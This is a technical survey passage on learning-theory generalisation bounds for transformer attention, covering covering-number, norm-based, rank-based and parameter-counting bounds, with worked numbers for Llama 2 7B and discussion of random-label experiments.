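Consider one head updating one position. Let z be the vector at that position and x_1, …, x_T the vectors in the context, all of length at most 1. The query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product, so we can treat M = W_Q W_Kᵀ as a single matrix:

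s_t = z M x_tᵀ

a = softmax(s_1, …, s_T)

h(X) = σ( a_1 · x_1 W_V + … + a_T · x_T W_V )

Here σ is an activation function, such as the ReLU, that never increases the distance between two vectors. An activation with a maximum slope above 1 would multiply the log covering number by the square of that slope. A final set of weights combines the coordinates of h(X) into a single number. Covering those weights adds one more term of the same kind, which involves only one vector per sequence.

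### How far the output can move

Suppose we replace M with an approximation M′ that changes each score by at most Δ. We then need to know how much the attention weights change in total.

If score j goes up slightly, weight j grows at the rate a_j(1 − a_j), and every other weight i shrinks at the rate a_i a_j. These rates are the entries of the Jacobian, the T × T table of softmax's derivatives. Adding up their absolute values gives

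Σ a_i(1 − a_i) + Σ a_i a_j (over i ≠ j) = 2 · (1 − Σ a_i²) ≤ 2

If no score changes by more than Δ, the attention weights change by at most 2Δ, summed over all positions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of positions, because the weights always add up to 1. In their conference slides, Edelman and colleagues call this smoothness property crucial for the generalisation result.

Let B_V be a limit on the spectral norm of W_V, so that every value vector has length at most B_V. The weighted sum then moves by at most 2B_V·Δ. Now replace W_V as well, with a matrix that changes each value vector by at most Δ_V. The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors, and an average of errors is no larger than the largest of them, so this adds at most Δ_V. Altogether,

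distance between h(X) and its approximation ≤ Δ_V + 2B_V·Δ

This is easy to lose at the softmax step. A single attention weight can change by as much as Δ/2 when it is near one half, but at most two weights can be near one half at once. Assuming a change of Δ/2 at all T positions is therefore far too pessimistic. It gives a total of TΔ/2, so the scores need a precision finer by a factor of order T, the log covering number grows by a factor of T², and the bound on the generalisation gap grows by a factor of T. With a context of 1,000 tokens, the same guarantee then needs about a million times as many training sequences.

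### Covering the scores and the values

We still need to cover two linear maps, x ↦ xMᵀ for the scores and x ↦ xW_V for the values. An error in the vector xMᵀ causes at most an equal error in the score, because z has length at most 1. Both maps act on one token at a time, and the head uses the same two maps at every position.

Since the maps are shared across positions, we can pool the tokens from all sequences into one sample of n = mT vectors. A cover that is accurate on this sample is accurate at every position of every sequence. In the bound for linear functions, the number of sample points affects only the number of choices at each correction, so the context length T appears only in ln(mT). If each position had its own value matrix, we would have to cover T matrices separately, and the log covering number would grow in proportion to T.

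For a matrix, the (2,1) norm, which is the sum of the lengths of the columns, replaces B. Each column computes one coordinate of the output, and dividing the permitted error among the coordinates in the best way gives this sum. S_V denotes the limit on the (2,1) norm of W_V, and S_M denotes the limit on that of Mᵀ. Up to constants, the term for the value map is S_V² · ln(mT)/Δ_V², and the term for the score map is S_M² · ln(mT)/Δ².

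To cover the head, we pair every representative of one map with every representative of the other. The numbers of representatives multiply, so their logarithms add. The total error Δ_V + 2B_V·Δ must not exceed ε, and dividing ε between the two parts as cheaply as possible gives

ln N(ε) ≤ c · ( S_V^(2/3) + (2B_V · S_M)^(2/3) )³ · ln(mT) / ε²

where c is a constant. The formula leaves out factors that grow no faster than the logarithm of d.

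S_V and S_M measure how much the value map and the score map can vary within their norm limits. B_V multiplies S_M because an error in the attention weights changes the output in proportion to the length of the value vectors. The powers of two thirds come from splitting ε between the two maps. If the token vectors had length up to r instead of 1, S_V would gain a factor of r and B_V · S_M a factor of r³, because each score multiplies two token vectors and the value vector contributes another factor of r.

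The right-hand side has the form C/ε² that chaining requires, so the generalisation gap is at most of order √(C/m), up to logarithms. With a million training sequences, lengthening the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises ln(mT) from 20.7 to 27.6. This increases C by a third and the bound on the gap by about 15%.

### What the norms hide

The first draft of the theorem, from 2021, depended explicitly on the width d, but Edelman and colleagues removed this dependence in the version published in 2022. The norms can still depend on d. If M is the identity matrix, it never stretches a vector, so its spectral norm is 1, but each of its d columns has length 1, so its (2,1) norm is d. For d = 1,000, S_M² is then a million, which is the number of entries in M. The bound improves on a count of the weights only if most columns are short.

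Norms also do not stay small by themselves. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* documents growing weights in transformer language models, including Google's T5 during pretraining. The limits in the theorem also have to be fixed before training. A standard remedy is to prove the bound for limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, divide the failure probability among them, and use the smallest limit that the trained weights satisfy. This loosens the bound only slightly, but the bound still gets worse as the weights grow.

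The norm-based bound goes to infinity as the scores are scaled up, which is odd because the same scaling pushes softmax towards hard attention, whose VC dimension is finite however large the weights are. In the bound, large weights count as complexity even where they only concentrate the head's attention on the highest-scoring tokens.

The logarithm of T may also be avoidable in some settings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, obtain a generalisation error that does not depend on the input length. They use the fact that attention treats its tokens as an unordered collection once each token's vector includes its position. Their analysis covers models such as BERT, which read the whole input at once, but not models that predict one token after another.

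### Several heads, normalisation and word order

A real attention layer adds up the outputs of H heads. To keep the total error below ε, each head must be accurate to ε/H, which multiplies its log covering number by H². Summing over the H heads brings the total increase to a factor of H³. Going from one head to twelve therefore multiplies the number of weights by 12, C by 1,728, and the bound on the gap by about 42.

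Residual connections don't change the bound for a single head, because they add the same fixed quantity, the input, to every function in the class, which leaves the distances between the functions unchanged. Edelman and colleagues model layer normalisation as a step that shortens any vector longer than 1 to length 1, which can't increase distances either. The usual form also lengthens short vectors, so it can magnify small differences.

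Word order is harder to handle. The head as written gives the same output if we shuffle the context, so transformers need some encoding of position. A common method adds a vector p_t to the token at position t. If the p_t are fixed in advance, the proof still works with input vectors of slightly larger norm. If they are learned, the pooling step fails because each position has its own free vector and we must cover all T of them. The log covering number can then grow linearly with T, and the bound on the gap can grow like √T.

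A cleverer proof could not remove this growth in general, because the Ω(T) lower bound by Dooley and colleagues rests on the same freedom.

He and Xing (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, tried to isolate the cost of trained positions in a small regression problem. Each prompt contains T pairs (x, y) with y = μ·x, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. The hidden vector μ changes from prompt to prompt, so a one-layer transformer must infer it from the pairs. Without positions, their bound on the Rademacher complexity shrinks as the prompts get longer, roughly like √(ln T/(mT)). Trained positions add the term

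C_PE · √n / √m

where n is the number of coordinates of x. This term does not shrink with T, so for long prompts it dominates.

The constant C_PE limits how far the position vectors can change the linear rule that the model effectively applies. He and Xing assume that this constant exists instead of deriving it from the architecture. The theorem also assumes that the trained attention matrix is already close to an ideal one. It therefore describes the penalty for using trained position vectors if their effect is bounded, which is weaker than a capacity bound for the whole class.

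Their simulations agree with the bound in direction. They trained on 309 prompts with n = 5 and a width of 1,024, tested on 9,991 others, and averaged six runs. They also multiplied the initial position vectors by 25 to make them comparable in size to the token vectors. The generalisation gap was larger with trained positions at every prompt length. With rotary encoding, which turns queries and keys by fixed angles and has no trained parameters, the gap was about the same as with no positions. But the order of the pairs carries no information in this task, so trained positions could only hurt performance. Order does matter in text, and a model without position information would have a higher expected loss there, regardless of its generalisation gap.

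### Functions of few inputs

A bound on the gap is of little use if the functions with small norms are not worth learning, so Edelman and colleagues also studied what heads with small norms can compute. They found that such a head can "create sparse variables", meaning that it can select a few positions from a long context and pass on their contents.

Suppose the input consists of T bits and the correct answer is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1. We give the positions nearly perpendicular code vectors, which requires a width of only order log T. We then choose M so that the three relevant positions get high scores and the rest get scores near zero. Each of the three then receives almost a third of the attention. If the values are the bits themselves, the head's output is close to 1 when all three are 1, and at most about 2/3 otherwise. A feed-forward layer can separate the two cases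 with a threshold between these values.

The same method works for any function of s bits. If the function depends only on how many of the bits are 1, the average is enough to compute it, and norms that grow like a power of s suffice. For an arbitrary function, the feed-forward layer may have to distinguish all 2^s patterns, and the norms grow exponentially with s. With these norms, the number of examples the bound requires grows quickly with s but only logarithmically with T.

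For this construction, the bound grows slightly faster with T than its explicit logarithm. To leave at most 1% of the attention for the other positions, the three relevant scores must exceed the rest by 10.4 when T is 1,000 and by 17.3 when T is a million. S_M must therefore also grow like ln T, which adds further factors of ln T to the bound.

Attention is in one sense biased towards functions of few inputs, since these functions fit within small norms and the bound guarantees that they generalise from few examples. But if M is zero, every position gets the same attention and the head returns the average of the whole context, which depends on all T inputs and needs even smaller norms. Edelman and colleagues point out in their slides that attention weights in trained models tend to be either sparse or close to uniform. Knowing which functions have small norms also doesn't tell us whether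 training finds them.

### Learning an AND of three bits

Edelman and colleagues tested the dependence on T by training transformer layers on the task just described. They drew strings of T random bits, labelled each with the AND of three hidden positions, and measured how large the training set had to be before the model stopped overfitting. As T went from 100 to 1,100, the number of examples needed grew much more slowly than T and was consistent with log T. (Over that range, T grows elevenfold and its logarithm by about half.)

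This is good evidence about training, because nothing in the setup indicated that the answer depended on three bits, and the model could have used any of the hundreds of irrelevant ones to memorise the labels. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. The models had trained positional embeddings, for which the theorem allows linear growth, so they did better than the theorem guarantees.

A simple count also predicts logarithmic growth. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100 and about 221 million out of 1,100. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so identifying the right three positions takes at least 18 examples in the first case and 28 in the second. Any method that finds a small AND consistent with the data would show similar growth, whether or not it used attention. The test also checks only how the bound changes with T, not how large it is.

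### Examples and computation

For sparse parity, this kind of bound gives an equally good guarantee, but training is much harder. The label is now 1 if an odd number of the three hidden bits are 1. Parity depends only on how many of these bits are 1, so a head and a feed-forward layer can represent it with moderate norms, and the number of examples needed again grows about as fast as log T. For T = 1,100, 40 random examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong choice of three positions.

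The right choice is harder to find in the parity task than in the AND task. In the AND task, each relevant bit is correlated with the label, which is 1 a quarter of the time when that bit is 1 and never when it is 0. Gradient descent can pick up such correlations one bit at a time. In the parity task, no single relevant bit is correlated with the label, and neither is any pair of them. Only all three together predict the label, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow until the search is nearly over.

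The difficulty grows quickly with the number of hidden bits. With ten of them among 1,000 positions, a hundred examples still determine the answer, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates. (If the labels contain no errors, one can solve for the hidden positions by linear algebra, given about T examples, but gradient descent does not work that way.)

Edelman and colleagues found that transformer layers could nevertheless learn parities of three bits on short inputs. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a while, then rose abruptly to 100%. A capacity bound doesn't show whether or when accuracy will rise, because it limits only the generalisation gap, and a model that guesses on both training and test data has no gap.

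## From one head to a deep transformer: depth, context length and rank

An approximation error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each can enlarge it. To keep the output error below ε, a cover has to approximate the early layers much more finely, and norm-based covers grow quickly as they get finer.

### How errors grow with depth

Edelman and colleagues place an output matrix W_C after each attention head and their simplified normalisation step between layers. The normalisation step can't increase distances. Suppose approximations in earlier layers have moved every input vector of a layer by at most η.

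Both the value vectors and the attention weights then change. Each value vector moves by at most B_V·η, so with fixed weights their average moves no further than that. A score depends on two token vectors, both of which have moved, so it changes by at most 2B_M·η, where B_M is a limit on the spectral norm of M = W_Q W_Kᵀ. The softmax weights then change by at most 4B_M·η in total, which moves the average by up to 4B_M·B_V·η. Finally, W_C can stretch the result by its own spectral norm, which is at most B_C. Altogether, one layer multiplies an error by at most

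λ = B_C · B_V · (1 + 4B_M)

*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) adapts a bound for deep transformers from Edelman and colleagues, and the adapted bound contains the same factor. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, so λ is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of a layer.

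An error in layer i can grow by a factor of λ^(L−i) before it reaches the output. Apart from this, the proof combines the covers of all the matrices in the same way as for several heads. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Edelman and colleagues' bound on the generalisation gap of a deep transformer is of order

S · λ^L · L^(3/2) / √m

where S is a limit on the (2,1) norms of the matrices. The width d and the context length T appear explicitly only in the logarithms.

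Edelman and colleagues say that exponential growth with depth is avoided if the spectral norms are at most 1. This condition is enough for a shortened form of the bound, in which the depth factor is the product of the spectral norms raised to a power of order L. It is not enough with the explicit factor, because λ is 5 when all three norms equal 1. An error in the first layer of a 12-layer network could then grow by a factor of 5^11, or about 49 million. With B_M = 1, B_C·B_V must be at most 1/5 to bring λ down to 1.

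A cover has to work for every function in the class, so the proof must allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up in the same direction at every layer. A trained network may never come near this case.

### Removing the context length

In the single-head bound, the term ln(mT) came from building each approximation out of corrections along the mT sample vectors. Trauger and Tewari use corrections that don't involve the sample. They limit a matrix's (1,1) norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Call this limit B. By a lemma of Bernard Maurey, some average of k very simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of B or −B or no nonzero entry at all, lies within B/√k of the original. (The distance here is the Frobenius norm of the difference, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) So k = B²/ε² simple matrices are enough. For a d × d matrix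 there are 2d² + 1 choices for each, which gives

ln N(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²) · ln(2d² + 1)

This approximates the matrix itself, so it is accurate for every input vector of length at most 1, and neither m nor T appears.

With a million sequences of 1,000 tokens and d = 1,024, the logarithm falls from 20.7 to 14.6, which by itself lowers the bound on the gap by only 16%. But the (1,1) norm in the new bound can be much larger than the (2,1) norm it replaces. For a d × d matrix with entries ±1/√d and perpendicular columns, the (2,1) norm is d and the (1,1) norm is d^(3/2), which is 32 times as large for d = 1,024. The new bound is therefore better mainly for matrices in which most entries are close to zero.

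For deep networks, Trauger and Tewari insert the new cover into the existing proof, so the bound still contains λ^L. For a single layer, they show more directly that the Rademacher complexity of a sum of H heads is at most the sum of the heads' separate complexities. Twelve heads then raise the bound by a factor of 12 instead of about 42, but this proof requires stricter limits on the value and output matrices.

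These results apply to a model that outputs a single number. To cover predicting a hidden word from a vocabulary of V words, Trauger and Tewari use a general inequality that multiplies the Rademacher complexity by about √V, or about 224 when V = 50,000.

They also trained a one-layer transformer to report the majority among nine hidden positions in a string of bits. With 300 training examples and strings of 20 to 200 bits, they saw no trend in the generalisation gap or in the size of the weights. This fits their theorem, but it fits the older one almost as well, since √ln(mT) grows by only 12% over that range. The gap they plotted at each length was the largest from five runs, which is noisy.

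A longer context may still need more data even when T does not appear in the bound, because the norms a head needs to single out a few positions grow with T.

### Using the rank

A d × d matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_d are the amounts for a particular set of d perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Specifying a matrix of rank r takes r(2d − r) numbers, which is far fewer than d² when r is much smaller than d. For example, if a model of width 768 has queries and keys with 64 coordinates, each head's matrix M has rank at most 64, so specifying it takes at most about 94,000 numbers instead of 590,000.

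Truong (2024), in *On Rank-Dependent Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers*, covers these numbers directly. If B is a limit on the spectral norm and c a constant,

ln N(ε) ≤ r(2d − r) · ln(cB/ε)

The resolution ε now appears only inside the logarithm, so making the cover 1,000 times finer adds 6.9 · r(2d − r) to its log covering number. The same refinement multiplies the log covering number of a norm-based cover by a million. At coarse resolutions the norm-based cover is often smaller, so Truong takes the smaller of the two at each level of the chaining argument. The fine levels then contribute less, which removes the factor of about ln m that chaining adds for norm-based covers.

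The drawback is that the width d moves back outside the logarithm. An early version of Truong's paper had only the rank r outside the logarithm, but its cover could use a different representative for each input, so it counted output vectors instead of functions. A matrix with a single nonzero row has rank 1 but still contains d free numbers, so the factor has to include the width. In the revised version, the factor is r(2d − r).

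Trained weight matrices typically have full rank, as Truong acknowledges, but many of their singular values may be small. Setting all but the r largest to zero changes a matrix's output by at most s_(r+1), the largest singular value removed, times the Euclidean norm of the input vector. One can therefore choose r to suit the required accuracy and treat it as an effective rank.

Truong's theorem covers a single layer. In a deep network, the required accuracy can be up to λ^L times finer, so fewer singular values are small enough to ignore.

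### Choosing between rank and norm after training

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, split each matrix into a low-rank part and a small remainder, and cover the two parts differently. They measure a matrix by its Schatten quantity

Q_p = s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_d^p

where the Schatten index p lies between 0 and 2. At p = 2 this is the squared Frobenius norm. At p = 0 every nonzero singular value counts as 1, so Q_0 is the rank. Values in between give a softer count, in which small singular values add less than large ones.

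The low-rank part contains all singular values above a threshold τ. Each adds more than τ^p to Q_p, so there are at most Q_p/τ^p of them. By the parameter count for low-rank matrices, the log covering number of this part is about 2d · Q_p/τ^p, up to a logarithmic factor. The singular values of the remainder are at most τ, so its Frobenius norm is at most τ√d and its (2,1) norm is at most τd. The norm-based bound on the remainder's log covering number is therefore about τ²d²/ε².

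Lowering τ makes the low-rank part more expensive and the remainder cheaper. At the value of τ where the two costs are equal, the total is of order

ln N(ε) ≈ Q_p^(2/(p+2)) · d^((2p+2)/(p+2)) / ε^(2p/(p+2))

At p = 0, ε disappears and the result reduces to the parameter count of a low-rank matrix. As p increases, the result depends more on the resolution ε.

This determines how much the depth matters. The early layers need a resolution of about ε/λ^L, and the bound on the gap contains the square root of the log covering number. The depth factor is therefore λ^(L/2) at p = 2, λ^(L/3) at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0. In the full theorem, each weight matrix W contributes a term

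Q_p(W)^(1/(p+2)) · d^((p+1)/(p+2)) · (L·λ^L)^(p/(p+2))

and the gap is at most of order √(ln(mT)/m) times the sum of these terms, plus smaller terms.

One can choose p separately for each matrix after seeing the trained weights. To allow this, Sakai and Imaizumi prove the bound for a grid of values of p and for successive doublings of Q_p, then combine the results with a weighted union bound. This adds only about √(L · ln(L + ln d) / m). The limits on the spectral norms must still be set before training.

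The table gives their comparison with earlier bounds. Each entry multiplies 1/√m, up to constants and logarithms, and every column assumes bounded spectral norms. Their row uses one value of p for all matrices, which lets them divide the error among the layers better.

| Bound | Frobenius norms at most F | Ranks at most r | Spectral norm limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and Imaizumi | √F · λ^(L/2) · L · d^(3/4) | √(r·L·d) | √L · d |
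| Edelman and colleagues | F · λ^L · L^(3/2) · √d | λ^L · L^(3/2) · √(r·d) | λ^L · L^(3/2) · d |
| Trauger and Tewari | F · λ^L · L^(3/2) · d | λ^L · L^(3/2) · √r · d | λ^L · L^(3/2) · d^(3/2) |

The table's entries for the two older bounds come from worst-case inequalities between norms. A trained matrix can have a much smaller (2,1) or (1,1) norm than the worst case, so the table does not prove that the new bound is always lower.

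If the spectral norms are at most 1, then F is at most √d, so √F · d^(3/4) is never smaller than F · √d. The improvement over Edelman and colleagues in the Frobenius column then comes entirely from the dependence on depth.

The model has 3L matrices with d² entries each, so √L · d in the last column is proportional to √P. If only the spectral norms are known, the new bound is therefore a parameter count. The omitted logarithms also hide some dependence on depth. At p = 0 the cover contains the logarithm of λ^L/ε, which includes L · ln λ. If λ is greater than 1, this can add another factor of √L and make the bound grow like √(PL). The VC dimension of hard-attention transformers contains the same product of parameters and layers.

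### Measurements on small BERT models

Sakai and Imaizumi applied the comparison to BERT Miniatures, a public family of small BERT models with different depths and widths. BERT has several heads and other parts that the theorem does not cover, so they adapted the leading factor of each bound to its architecture and computed the result from the trained weights as a proxy for the bound. They divided each proxy by its value for the shallowest model of the same width, or for the narrowest model of the same depth. The proxy for their own bound grew more slowly with both depth and width than the proxy for Edelman and colleagues' bound.

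However, the selected value of p was 0 for every matrix in every layer and head, so the experiment gives no example of the intermediate values that distinguish the theorem from a bound based on rank alone. This is partly because each head's matrices have rank at most 64 by design. The singular values of the feed-forward matrices decay more slowly, and for these matrices the depth and width factors outweighed any gain from a larger p.

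A made-up matrix with d = 1,000 and singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000 shows how strongly depth favours p = 0. Its term in the bound is 1,000 at p = 0 and about 196 times (L·λ^L)^(1/3) at p = 1. With 12 layers and λ = 1, the p = 1 term is about 450, so accounting for the decay in singular values gives a smaller term than using the rank alone. With only four layers but λ = 5, it is about 2,650, and the rank alone gives the smaller term.

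At p = 0 the proxy also contains little information about training. Random matrices of the same shape almost always have the largest rank the architecture permits. If the trained matrices also have full rank, as Truong says is typical, an untrained model would have the same proxy value. The slower growth in the experiment then shows mainly that counting parameters avoids the large products of norms.

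Sakai and Imaizumi expect the absolute bounds to be vacuous for models of this size. They compared only growth rates, because the theorems leave constants unspecified and the released models come without the training losses needed to measure a generalisation gap.

### Rates faster than 1/√m

All the bounds so far shrink like 1/√m at best. In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim for 1/m. They bound the excess risk of a model with the lowest possible training loss, which is its expected loss minus that of the best function in the class.

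Their tool is the offset Rademacher complexity. Let g_f(z) be the excess loss of the function f on example z, compared with the best function in the class. The offset version subtracts a penalty from the usual score:

E_σ [ max over f of (1/m) · Σ ( σ_i g_f(z_i) − β g_f(z_i)² ) ]

A function far from the best one can match the random signs well by luck, but it also incurs a large penalty. For N functions, the maximum is at most (1 + ln N)/(2βm) with the penalty and, by Massart's lemma, at most √(2 ln N/m) without it. With ln N = 100, m = 10,000 and β = 1/2, the bounds are about 0.01 and 0.14, respectively.

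For an infinite class, the resulting bound on the excess risk has the form

(a/m) · (1 + ln N(ε)) + 8ρε

where ρ is the slope limit of the loss and a depends on ρ and the size of the outputs. For norm-based covers, ln N(ε) is C/ε². But in their norm-based theorem for deep transformers, Li and colleagues insert ln(C/ε²), which takes the logarithm of a quantity that is already a log covering number. With C/ε² in its place, the best choice of ε gives a rate of (C/m)^(1/3). This is slower than the ordinary √(C/m): when m is a million times C, the two are 0.01 and 0.001.

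With rank-based covers, the method gives a rate near 1/m, because ln N(ε) grows only like ln(1/ε) and setting ε to 1/m therefore increases the bound only slightly. The depth factor also moves inside the logarithm. But Li and colleagues took their rank-based cover from the early version of Truong's paper. With the corrected cover, the bound is roughly the number of free parameters in the low-rank matrices divided by m, times logarithms. It is useful only if there are more independent training sequences than free parameters in those matrices.

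The proof also assumes that g_f is never negative, meaning the best function in the class must be at least as good as every other function on every input. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of the lower bound of order 1/√m for yes-or-no classification.

### Residual connections and next-token training

Sakai and Imaizumi analyse a model with one head per layer, no residual connections and a simplified normalisation step. The model's output comes from a single position, whereas a language model predicts a token at every position.

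Residual connections matter more in a deep network than in a single head. An error reaches the next layer both through the attention head and through the connection around it, so the growth factor per layer becomes 1 + λ, which is greater than 1 however small the weights are. With λ = 0.1 and 32 layers, errors can grow by a factor of 21.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, analyse transformers with several heads, residual connections and the mask that prevents a position from reading later tokens. They bound the size of a cover by counting parameters, so norms and depth factors appear only in logarithms, where a product over L layers still contributes a term proportional to L. They assume that layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant.

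They also treat each token as a training example, although the tokens in a sequence depend on one another. Their assumption, called φ-mixing, is that this dependence decays exponentially with distance. Knowing one part of a text may then change the probability of an event k tokens later by at most about exp(−k), with adjustable constants. For m independent sequences of T tokens, the bound on the excess risk is of order

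√(P/(mT)) + √(1/T) + (a term for differences between the sequences' sources)

The parameter count P is now divided by the number of tokens, mT, instead of the number of sequences, m. For a billion parameters and 20 million sequences of 1,000 tokens, √(P/(mT)) is about 0.22, while √(P/m) is about 7.

The mixing assumption is doubtful for natural text. A name on the first page of a document makes the same name much more likely thousands of tokens later. Li and colleagues say the assumption needs empirical checking.

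The other two terms also limit how tight the bound can be. The √(1/T) term does not shrink as the number of sequences grows. Averaging over more independent sequences should reduce the error, so this term probably comes from the method of proof. The last term is four times the maximum loss, multiplied by a measure of how much token frequencies differ between sources. If the loss can reach 13 nats and this measure is 0.05, this term alone is 2.6 nats.

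To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained nine models with 2 million to 310 million parameters on Chinese text. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For a model with 29 million parameters, test perplexity fell from 3.17 with half of the training sequences to 1.49 with all of them, which is consistent with the role of m in the bound. With all the data, test perplexity fell from 5.76 for the smallest model to 1.05 for the largest, while √P grew about twelvefold. This improvement with model size doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but it couldn't have been predicted from the bound either.

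Their test of sequence length is harder to interpret. A model trained on sequences of at most 64 tokens had a perplexity of 316,024 on test sequences of up to 512 tokens, but only 1.10 on sequences of up to 64. This looks like a failure at positions the model had never seen in training, which is a different problem from the generalisation gap. The training and test texts also came from different datasets, so the condition that both have the same source does not hold. A perplexity of 1.05 means a loss of only 0.05 nats per token, which suggests most of the scored tokens were trivial to predict.

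## What the bounds give for a model of realistic size

For a language model of ordinary size, all the main capacity bounds are vacuous, most of them by a wide margin. Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, has roughly P = 7 billion parameters, L = 32 layers, width d = 4,096 and context length T = 4,096, and was trained on about D = 2 trillion tokens. Cutting the training data into full-length sequences and treating them as independent gives m ≈ 490 million examples.

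Most of the theorems leave their constants unspecified, so we set every unknown constant to 1. The results therefore illustrate the size of the bounds but are not proven bounds for this model. Constants in such proofs tend to be well above 1, so the true bounds are probably looser.

### Counting the weights

For hard attention, Yang and colleagues bound the VC dimension by a constant times PL · log₂(TP). Here PL is 2.2 × 10¹¹ and the logarithm is 44.7, which gives a VC dimension v of about 10¹³. The bound on the gap is of order √(v/m), or about 143, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√m, reducing it to 1 would take about 20,500 times as much data, or 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

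The theorem of Dooley and colleagues for softmax attention bounds the VC dimension by a quantity that grows at least as fast as P²T⁴. Keeping only these factors gives a much larger bound on the gap, about 5 × 10¹².

Counting the bits that store the weights gives a tighter bound. At 16 bits per weight, ln|H| is about 7.8 × 10¹⁰, and the union bound for finite classes limits the gap to √(ln|H|/(2m)), which is 8.9. This bound has no unspecified constants, and it holds for any architecture, including one with softmax and layer normalisation, because it counts only the possible settings of the weights. To bring it below 1, the weights would have to be stored in about 0.2 bits each.

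The value of 8.9 applies to a loss between 0 and 1. For next-token loss, it is multiplied by the range of the loss, as in the bound that *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from. If smoothing caps the loss at 13 nats, the bound allows a gap of about 116 nats per token, whereas uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats per token.

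### Using the norms

Norm-based bounds depend on the sizes of the weights instead of their number, but they can grow exponentially with depth. In the shortened form of the theorem by Edelman and colleagues, the log covering number contains the limit on the spectral norms raised to a power of order L, where L is the number of layers. If the limit is 2 and the power is exactly L, this factor is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, for a model with 32 layers.

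The bound on the gap contains its square root, 2¹⁶. Multiplying this by d/√m and setting the other norms to 1 gives about 12,000, or about 65,000 with the factor √ln(mT). The explicit growth factor per layer, λ, gives a far worse result. With all three norms equal to 2, λ is 36 and λ^L is about 6 × 10⁴⁹.

A limit of 2 is also optimistic. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (Emadi, 2026) measured the spectral norm of the query-key matrix M = W_Q W_Kᵀ in trained models. The mean was 4.9 in Mistral-7B, which has nearly the same shape as our example, and 198 in Llama-2-13B. The covering proof also assumes token vectors of length 1, whereas normalisation in these models produces vectors of length about √d, which is 64 here. Attention scores in Mistral-7B can therefore be about 4,096 times as large as they would be with vectors of length 1, before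 the model divides them by √128. Including both factors in M raises its mean norm from 4.9 to roughly 1,800.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model's norms small by restricting its weight matrices throughout training. They combined the limits for the network's components into a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, against 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. If this number entered a bound on the generalization gap as the depth factor, offsetting it would take about 10⁵²⁸ training sequences.

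On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the enormous Lipschitz bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case, but a cover still has to allow for that case.

Sakai and Imaizumi avoid the depth factor by using the rank. When the class has limits on the spectral norms and no other restriction, their bound is of order

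d · √(L/m) · √ln(mT)

The first part is 1.05, which looks almost useful. The logarithmic factor raises it to 5.6.

This again amounts to counting parameters, but for a model with only three d × d matrices per layer. A standard layer has several attention matrices and a wide feed-forward layer, about 12d² weights in total, so in our example d²L is only about a thirteenth of P. With the full parameter count, the first part becomes √(P/m), or 3.8, and the logarithm raises it to 20. The value near 1 comes from the simplified architecture and from setting the constants to 1.

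| Bound | Expression, with unknown constants set to 1 | Value | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | √(PL · log₂(TP) / m) | 143 | Hard attention, yes-or-no answers |
| Norms, with spectral norms at most 2 | 2^(L/2) · d · √(ln(mT) / m) | 65,000 | Simplified softmax transformer |
| Spectral norm limits only, by rank | d · √(L · ln(mT) / m) | 5.6 | Simplified softmax transformer |
| 16-bit weights as a finite class | √(16P · ln 2 / (2m)) | 8.9 | Any architecture, loss between 0 and 1 |

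A bound above 1 is vacuous for an error rate, which can't exceed 1. How the middle two rows rank against the last row means little, because only the last row's bound includes all its constants.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous, and norm-based bounds as generally vacuous. It adds that many norm-based bounds can't be computed because they contain unknown constants.

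### Fitting random labels

A large upper bound might only mean that the proof is loose, and a better proof could give a smaller bound. To rule this out, we need a lower bound on the capacity of the class, which we can get by training a network on random yes-or-no labels. If we write both the labels and the network's answers as ±1, a network with accuracy a has an average product of answer and label of 2a − 1. The best function in the class does at least as well, so reaching 95% accuracy on typical random labels shows that the Rademacher complexity is at least about 0.9.

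Nobody can compute the maximum in the definition of Rademacher complexity exactly for a large network. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops a practical substitute that avoids this computation.

The best-known experiment of this type predates the transformer. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained standard image classifiers on these labels without changing the settings. An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on test images, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels, and still without regularisation, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored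 85.75% on the test.

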